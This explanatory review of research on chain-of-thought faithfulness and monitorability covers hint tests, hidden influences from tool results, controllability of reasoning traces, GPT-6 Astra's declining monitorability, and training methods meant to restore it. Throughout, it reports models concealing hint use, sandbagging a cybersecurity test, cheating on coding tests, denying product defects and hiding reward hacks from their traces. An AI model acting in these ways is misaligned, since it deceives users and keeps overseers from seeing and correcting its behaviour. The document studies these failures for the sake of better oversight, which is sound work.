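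*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained for long reasoning. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

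Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young gives likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the new study used broader criteria for an acknowledgement. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that models have become more open about hints.

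Even within Young's study, the rate depended on the method used to judge the traces. One method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three language models. The other asked a Claude model whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so a passing mention was not enough. The table shows the percentage of switched answers that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

| Hint | Claude judge | Keywords, then three models |
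|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods differ by 43 percentage points for the professor's opinion. Most traces evidently mentioned the professor, but many then gave other reasons for the answer, and it is debatable whether such traces are faithful.

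Models often acknowledge the hint in the trace but not in the final answer shown to the user. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a final answer that gives no reasons would also leave out the hint.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave medical questions with misleading hints to three commercial models whose full reasoning isn't public. The models followed the hints 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The newest models are hard to compare because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and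 Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently.

Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer doesn't reliably reveal the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting reasoning into models' traces changed their answers, but most models rarely said so when asked. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the influence about 71% of the time when the inserted reasoning was plausible, but only 17.9% when it was extreme.

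Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in ordinary use. If a model answers "yes" both to "Is A larger than B?" and to "Is B larger than A?", with a different plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments was probably written to fit an answer already chosen. The paper found that models trained for long reasoning contradicted themselves this way less often, but still did so.

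### When the hint comes from a tool

Standard hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent can also be influenced by the emails, files and search results it reads. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations on 15 openly available models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

One of their scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also gets a cue that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it takes the form of either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views. Gema and colleagues then check whether the answer leans the user's way and whether the trace records a decision to tailor it. Merely mentioning the user's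 politics doesn't count. Their main measure is

unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and 30 of those 50 traces record it, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. They adopted the preference without recording the decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often with tool results.

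Some of this gap may be due to coincidence. Each preference has only two sides, so an answer can match the cue by chance, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched it, depending on how the model received the cue. If cues from tools influence models less, more of the matches will be due to chance, and the traces for those answers will have no decision to follow the cue to record. Gema and colleagues reduce the number of chance matches by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, but some will remain.

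Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded less of what they took from user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

### Reasoning that no longer matters

When a prompt hints at the answer, a model can write a normal-looking trace whose steps play no part in producing that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. The paper distinguishes sufficiency (the trace contains the information needed for the answer) from necessity (the model relies on the trace). A complete and correct derivation can be sufficient even if the model took its answer straight from the hint.

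*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the reasoning steps that affected the answer in 100 examples, with and without a cue. The traces had about the same number of steps in both versions, but far fewer of those steps affected the answer when the cue was present.

The same thing happened in the 37 examples where the model already agreed with the cue. An ordinary hint test discards such cases because the answer doesn't change. But with the cue, the model's answer mostly stopped depending on the written steps, so hint tests can miss some of the influence they are meant to detect. In the five examples where the model resisted the cue, the number of steps that mattered hardly changed, but that is too few examples to establish a pattern.

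### Traces from the wrong maze

If a model's answers depended on the meaning of its symbols, training it on meaningless ones should make its answers worse. *Beyond Semantics* tested this with a small model that learned to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, the model writes a search in named steps. For example, the step "create 3 4 c5 c7" adds to the search the cell at column 3, row 4, which is 5 moves from the start and an estimated 7 from the goal. A "close" step marks a cell as finished. Every step has an exact definition, so a program can replay the search and check whether it is valid for the maze.

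The researchers trained one model on mazes paired with their correct paths and search traces. A second model got the same correct paths but with traces from unrelated mazes, and a third got the paths without traces. The table gives results on new mazes of the type used in training.

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces, among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no trace |
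| Paths and matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on the wrong traces did slightly better than the one trained on the right ones. In another pair of models, trained on mazes with loops, the gap was much larger on an unfamiliar type of maze, where the model trained on wrong traces scored 95.4% and the other scored 62.1%. A reader of the wrong traces would have seen a well-formed search, but of a different maze from the one in the problem.

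During training, those traces had no connection to the maze in the question, so the written cells probably gave the model no information about it. The benefit must have come from something else, possibly the additional forward passes, since later passes can read activations from earlier positions. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first but recovered as the share swapped approached 100%.

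Irrelevant traces don't help on every task, and they brought no benefit on the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used. The model trained on these traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 20% of those with 15. Always answering zero would score about 15% overall.

Scrambled traces were more useful than irrelevant ones. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled only about the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace, the model solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on intact traces. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, so the model may have used them in an order that no person could follow.

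Larger models, fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language, give similar results. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models with one to two billion parameters often gave correct answers with incorrect traces. In one experiment on bAbI, a test about short stories, 71.5% of responses had a correct answer but an incorrect trace, and 22.6% got both right. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, models trained on incorrect traces answered better than models trained on correct ones.

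These studies all show that correct answers don't require meaningful symbols, but not that symbols are meaningless in a model trained on sound traces. Zhu and colleagues trained a multiplication model on correct working, and when a value in its working was edited, the model usually gave the product predicted from that edit. A model whose output didn't depend on the meaning of its carries would not do this.

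Valid symbols can also suggest abilities that the model lacks. In the word problems, the intact training traces never contained unneeded quantities, and models trained on them calculated only the quantities that the question needed. Earlier researchers had interpreted this as planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity, only 40% of its traces for problems with 15 operations were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for training on the intact traces.

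In another test, the text of the problem stayed the same but the question asked about a different quantity. The original model sometimes continued towards the quantity that the old question asked for. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. More than 90% of these traces still had no unneeded steps, so the model did respond to the new question, but a concise trace was weaker evidence of planning than it had seemed.

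The symbols can also carry extra information that readers don't notice. Studies cited by Levy and colleagues show that models can be trained to hide content in text that people can read normally. Checking that every visible step is true would not reveal this content.

### How strict should the standard be?

A test that requires a trace to mention everything that influenced an answer would fail every trace, because a forward pass involves billions of calculations and a readable text has to leave out nearly all of them. Levy and colleagues add that the same tokens have to hold what the model needs next and also describe what it has already done. The best text for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

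Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly class incomplete traces as unfaithful. They tested three small models and found that when a model switched its answer after being given a hint, its trace left out the hint at least 80% of the time. Replacing each of these traces with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings. In those cases, the model had been using a trace that the hint test classed as unfaithful.

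To measure how much of a hint's effect passed through the trace, they compared combinations of questions and traces. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint, and cₕ the trace written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither the hint nor the trace written under it. If adding only the hint raises this to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If adding only the trace raises it to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3. With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every test, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

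This is good evidence that the model used its written reasoning to reach its answer. But an overseer would read an argument for C without learning that the professor's opinion had led the model to make it.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the hint would appear if the model had more attempts. Of n traces in which the answer switches, let m mention the hint. The chance that a random selection of k traces includes at least one mention is

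1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 traces, two of which mention the hint, the chance is 20% for one trace and about 78% for five. For Google's Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, it approached 90% for 16 traces. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks it hardly rose at all.

The researchers interpret the increase to mean that the model's reasoning reflects the hint every time but states it only sometimes. The increase doesn't establish this, because a model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces would also reach about 89% after 16 attempts, although one that never mentioned it would stay at zero. A person overseeing a model usually has only one trace to read. The language model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was also inaccurate: only 36% of the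 mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The comparisons with other tests still held up when the researchers excluded every trace containing words from the hint.

### Do failures matter when the steps weren't needed?

A model doesn't need to write anything to follow a hint like "the answer is C", so it can leave the hint out of its reasoning without affecting its answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, tested whether models still omit hints that they have to work out. METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with hints that ranged from trivial to complex. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

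METR judged traces by two standards. The strict standard requires a trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the calculation, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation. A trace that attributes the 23 to divine inspiration fails both because it also leaves out the calculation.

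The models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. But among 21,272 traces in which the model needed written steps to work out the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. This is strong evidence that the calculations appear in the trace when the model needs to write them. It doesn't show that the models disclose where the calculations came from, which may be what an overseer most wants to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also usually ignored the clues, so METR had to use a special prompt, which it acknowledges could have made the models mention clues more often.

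*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5. Its simple hints gave the answer directly. A more complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter for (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is C.

With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted answer more often than it chose that answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they generally wrote out the decoding. Dhoot and Hao point out that models may have been unable or unwilling to decode some hints, so a low rate of silent following doesn't prove they were inclined to be open.

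In another experiment, models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. For every combination of model and task, they followed a hint without mentioning it in fewer than 30% of cases. Dhoot and Hao warn that training against a monitor could stop models from writing out the decoding.

### Useful without being complete

An incomplete trace can be enough for an overseer who only needs to detect certain behaviour. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the mathematics problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases in which the solver had. It did almost as well with trivial clues, which the traces often left out. A model that gives the right answer without deriving it leaves signs of a shortcut even if it never mentions one.

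The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. If one trace in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. That may be acceptable where people can investigate each alarm, but a flagged trace would not be proof of cheating.

Gema and colleagues found a less favourable case when they asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect whether an answer had been tailored to a user's preference. It rated an answer that followed the preference as more tailored than one that didn't in 71% to 73% of comparisons. Reading the trace improved this by one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. Tailoring an opinion takes no calculation, so the model has little need to write anything about it. METR's detector had an easier task, because solving a hard problem honestly takes many more visible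 steps than copying an answer.

### What a named format can change

Named steps reduce omissions that the designer foresaw, such as skipping a rule when calculating a medical score. These omissions are harder to notice in prose.

A strict format can hide an influence that the designer didn't foresee and that prose would have revealed. Suppose a doctor's note includes the score the doctor expects, and the model adjusts a rule to match it. A model reasoning in prose might write "the doctor expects a 3". A format that allows only get_data, eval_rule and sum_rules has no place for this, so the model can write every required step without mentioning it. The designer could add a step for listing influences, but the mixed results that Gema and colleagues got from asking for sources suggest that models would not always fill it in accurately.

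A model can write steps in the required format without using them. Training that rewards the format encourages the model to write every step, including those it doesn't need. In the audit of medical formulas, nearly half of the traces failed an exact check of their arithmetic without any loss of accuracy, although rounding may explain many of these failures. Named values help because an experimenter can edit one and predict the result. Having software carry out the steps solves the problem for the parts that software can handle.

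Stated definitions make some private meanings easier to detect. The shifted Catalan numbers, for example, fail as soon as someone applies the rule. But a program that checks only the form of the steps would accept every well-formed trace from the wrong maze. To find the fault, it would have to compare the cells with the maze in the question. A step such as sport_for("scored a touchdown") has no equivalent of the maze to check against, and a reader may believe it did what its name says because the name is familiar.

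A fixed format also leaves less room for extra information than prose does, because the model has fewer choices about what to write. A carry in long multiplication has at most nine possible values, and the calculation determines which one is correct. A free-text field gives the model most of the choices it would have in prose, even if the rest of the trace looks like a program.

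## Do stronger models still need to write their reasoning out?

The models METR tested almost always wrote out the calculations they couldn't do without writing. This becomes less reassuring to an overseer as models learn to do more without writing, and they have learned quickly. Without written working, the best model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested before GPT-6 Astra could solve only mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes. Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes.

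### Mathematics without working

AISI, a British government research body, measured no-CoT capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer without writing intermediate steps. It expresses difficulty as the time a student who is good at mathematics competitions would need. The forty-minute figure for Astra describes how hard the problems are for people. It isn't the time Astra took, and it doesn't measure how many steps Astra carried out in its activations. The figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that AISI published in December.

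The jump may be smaller than it looks, because Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. AISI also tested Astra for the model's system card, OpenAI's public account of its safety tests, and gave this warning there. Outside researchers can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't let the public run Astra with its reasoning switched off.

Suppose a problem would take the student 20 minutes. An older model had to write out at least part of the working to solve it. Astra might solve it in its activations, so its trace could omit any part of the working without affecting the answer. The trace may still be accurate, but a reader now has to rely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning.

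Mathematics is only a proxy for the tasks that worry overseers. A competition problem comes with all the information needed to solve it, while a plan to copy a model onto another computer would depend on what the model found along the way. Nobody has shown how results measured in minutes of mathematics translate to that kind of planning. In AISI's broader but less specific technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

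### What monitors could detect in 2025

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how well one OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, could detect what other models were doing. They used three types of test:

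- Intervention tests change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer, as hint tests do. In one, the prompt warned a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to know a lot about cybersecurity. The model's trace included "So choose C to be wrong."
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. The monitor looks for signs of one of these solutions.
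- Outcome tests use situations in which the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated.

Guan and colleagues scored the monitor with

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of the other cases that it correctly clears. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 cheating programs and wrongly flags 45 of 900 honest ones, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates.

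At every level of reasoning effort, a monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. A monitor that saw everything did best. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, at the scale OpenAI was then using, did not make monitoring noticeably harder. Developers could also make monitoring easier by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, though this slightly reduced ability and used more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's new reasoning also helped.

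Guan and colleagues also found that monitorability was generally quite low when traces were short or when the monitor saw only actions. This limitation on their results has since become more important. One reason they gave for expecting monitorability to decline was that larger models rely less on written reasoning.

### Control over the trace

Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about what it writes in its reasoning trace. A model that can leave out a word on request might also be able to leave out signs of misbehaviour.

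In March 2026 most models seemed to have little ability to control their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with one instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

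Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one seven-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the controllability score to less than a tenth of what it had been. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

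They rose within six months. The system card for Astra compares three OpenAI models on traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The low scores in March also didn't apply to every model then in use. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a forum note from October, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model. Nobody had known this because Google released the model before the test existed. Part of the change after March therefore came from researchers testing more models.

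In AISI's December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

Developers can accidentally make omissions more common. Cheng quotes a Google safety report on a small training run in which the reward process had access to the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) that the model left out of its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the reward process, the share stayed roughly constant. Developers can at least avoid this cause of omissions.

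### GPT-6 Astra

The Astra system card uses the same three kinds of monitor as the 2025 evaluations. Monitors that read only the trace found less evidence of misbehaviour than they had with earlier models. Astra also writes shorter traces, so a monitor has less to read. OpenAI's researchers said that monitors that see both the trace and the actions, the kind the company uses in practice, still worked reliably.

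Prompting Astra to be easier to monitor didn't help monitors catch more than usual, although prompting it to be harder to monitor made them catch less. A company therefore can't recover the lost information just by asking the model for it.

One result in the system card supports the view that necessary reasoning remains visible. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a second mathematics problem during its main task without being noticed, and chose problems that should require written reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw everything always detected the extra work. However, the monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than looking for unspecified misbehaviour.

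OpenAI wrote that if future models declined as much as Astra had, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is already gradually diminishing.

### Running the same layers again

Critics blamed Astra's design. In early September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, and stories such as Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) spread the report. A standard network runs each layer once per token, while a network with recurrent depth, also called a looped network, runs some layers several times, starting each round from the activations the last one produced.

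Looping lets a model do more steps between written tokens. The 40-layer model that worked out its first unwritten carry at layer 10 could work out at most 30 more. Running its last 20 layers twice raises that limit to 50 without extra tokens or parameters, and nothing in the trace shows the extra steps.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of computation with nothing readable in it. It grows in proportion to the number of layers run, so here it rises by half. Gemma 3 1B had to write at least 51 tokens to complete the invented task of 100,000 operations. A model with 1.5 times the depth would have to write at least 34.

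In *Red Alert*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. He also pointed out that better monitoring might have prevented a recent security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. The article noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. That paper, by Korbak and colleagues, also recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability.

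Pachocki replied on 2 September in a statement that IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) published in Chinese translation. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice that of GPT-4, and wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. But Pachocki also agreed that monitoring was fragile and getting harder, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

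If the figure is right, Astra is far from a model that reasons for thousands of steps in unreadable vectors. Doubling the depth would roughly halve the number of tokens a model must write during a long task, which is a real loss, but many would remain. Depth also seems unlikely to explain the whole jump from six minutes to 40, although we can't rule that out by comparing units as different as human minutes and network layers.

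Opaque serial depth is an upper bound, and a model may use only a small part of the depth its layers allow. Two models with the same number of layers can therefore differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do without writing it out, depending on how they were trained.

### Perplexity

Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next token of existing text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. For a text of N tokens,

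perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the two tokens of a very short text, its perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more unwritten reasoning because texts often give a result without the working. To predict the digits after "3773 × 20 =", a model has to calculate them in its forward passes, because it can't write notes while learning to predict someone else's text. As it gets better at such predictions, it can do more without notes.

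In November 2026 Pachocki and colleagues published the study OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines how four factors affect no-CoT capability and controllability, which serve as two indirect measures of monitorability:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
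| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text that models generated | Can increase control over the trace |

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning out, and one that can control its trace may never use that control to hide anything. It still concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

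The finding on architecture partly supports the critics of looping. It confirms that design can matter, but not that it mattered much in Astra. The finding on reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with the March result, in which such training greatly reduced control. That result came from one small model trained on mathematics, so the effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards.

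In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (5 December 2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity, before further training, correlates strongly with the finished model's capability without chain of thought. The post argues that improving perplexity reliably lets a model do more work without putting it into words, and that changes in architecture can add to this effect. In response, draganover asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

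A correlation across models doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity are often also larger and newer. The distinction may matter little to an overseer, because developers pursue all of these improvements together. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't give that up without giving up a main source of progress.

OpenAI has proposed slowing AI development by capping perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among openly available reasoning models with the same base perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). These gains came from outside pretraining, mainly from later training. If draganover is right about perplexity, a cap might hold back unwritten reasoning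 more than overall progress. Neither post tested this, and Ivanov says the estimate may not apply to closed models.

### Giving a model fewer layers

Developers could also try to limit unwritten reasoning directly. Pavlova and colleagues reward a model for ending its forward passes early, aiming to leave it less spare computation for hidden planning. After every fifth layer, they add a small component that gives the probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its activations pass unchanged to the output, so the skipped layers compute nothing for this token and store nothing new for later ones.

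In the first stage of training, the model learns where it can stop without changing what it writes. The original model serves as the teacher. At each layer k, the researchers convert the activations into a prediction of the next token and measure how far it is from the final prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence Dₖ. The target probability of stopping at that layer, if the model hasn't already stopped, is

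sₖ = 2 · (1 − σ(c · Dₖ))

where σ is a function that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. If a layer's prediction already matches the final one, Dₖ is 0 and the model should stop. If Dₖ is 1, the target is about 54% when c is 1, but under 4% when c is 4. The constant c therefore sets how cautious the model is.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning pushes the model to stop earlier than it otherwise would:

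reward = task reward − λ · (average exit layer) − β · (distance from the original model)

A larger λ favours early stopping over accuracy. The last term keeps the model's writing close to what it was.

The researchers measured the trade-off after the first stage by testing a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 school mathematics problems. Another language model, GPT-5, rated the coherence of the writing from 1 to 10.

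| Caution (c) | Coherence | Tokens that stopped early | Layers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% |
| Original model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% |

Cutting layer use by more than about 8% destroyed the writing, at least before reinforcement learning. Pavlova and colleagues tested the second stage on a four-billion-parameter model, using questions about what characters in a story know or believe. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, though the test had only 60 questions. Layer use fell by about three percentage points, or roughly one layer in a network of 36.

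In principle, this method could make written symbols necessary. A model with too few layers to compute a carry and use it within one pass has to write the carry down. But the results so far fall well short of this. The penalty applies to the average number of layers used, so the model can still use every layer for a difficult token, which may be where hidden reasoning would take place. The longest unwritten stretch of computation can therefore be as long as before. A hard limit on layers would shorten it, but the model would probably lose some abilities.

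### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, leave the network as it is and change what it writes. They reward traces for their mutual information with the output given the question, I(O; Z | X), where O is the output, Z the trace and X the question. This measures how much the trace helps predict the output beyond what the question alone allows.

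To estimate it, they have the model write several traces and outputs for the same question. They then ask how probable each output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after all the traces:

reward = (1/|o|) · [ log p(o | x, z) − log( average over z′ of p(o | x, z′) ) ]

Here |o| is the length of the output in tokens, and z′ runs over all the traces for that question, including z. Suppose an output of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the three other traces. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the choice of trace would make no difference.

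The researchers add two safeguards. They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how far the model's outputs can move from the original model's when both are given the same trace. Without this limit, a model could earn the reward by giving its traces new private meanings. The training uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to evade.

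Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative:

- GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, after training to write shorter traces.
- A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests without mentioning it in its trace.
- Another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers and to keep its reasons out of the trace.

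A language model scored the first model's traces from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable they were. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, shortening had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

The table gives results for the other two models.

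| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other programs that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Coding: correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Defects: answers that denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Defects: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

By these figures, the share of all programs that cheated without the monitor noticing fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating, and the rest from better detection. The researchers call the first route replacement, in which the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour, and the second revelation, in which it behaves as before but its trace shows what it is doing.

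Longer traces explain little of the gain on the coding task. Rewarding length alone produced traces about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Removing copies of the final answer from the traces hardly affected the results. Without the limit on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

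This training rewards a model only if its output depends on the trace it wrote. To calculate the reward, the researchers place different traces before the same output, which is a kind of text edit. In the coding experiment, they also had one version of the model write code from another version's traces. The improvement came mainly from the new version's traces, which the old version could already turn into correct code.

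But the method doesn't make the symbols necessary. A model could reach an answer while reading the question, write a trace that leads to that answer, and then follow the trace. The output would depend on the trace, even though the model could have reached it without one. The method also gives every trace a score of zero when all traces lead to the same output. If a model always answers 14 to 7 × 2, for example, an accurate carry scores no higher than a meaningless one.

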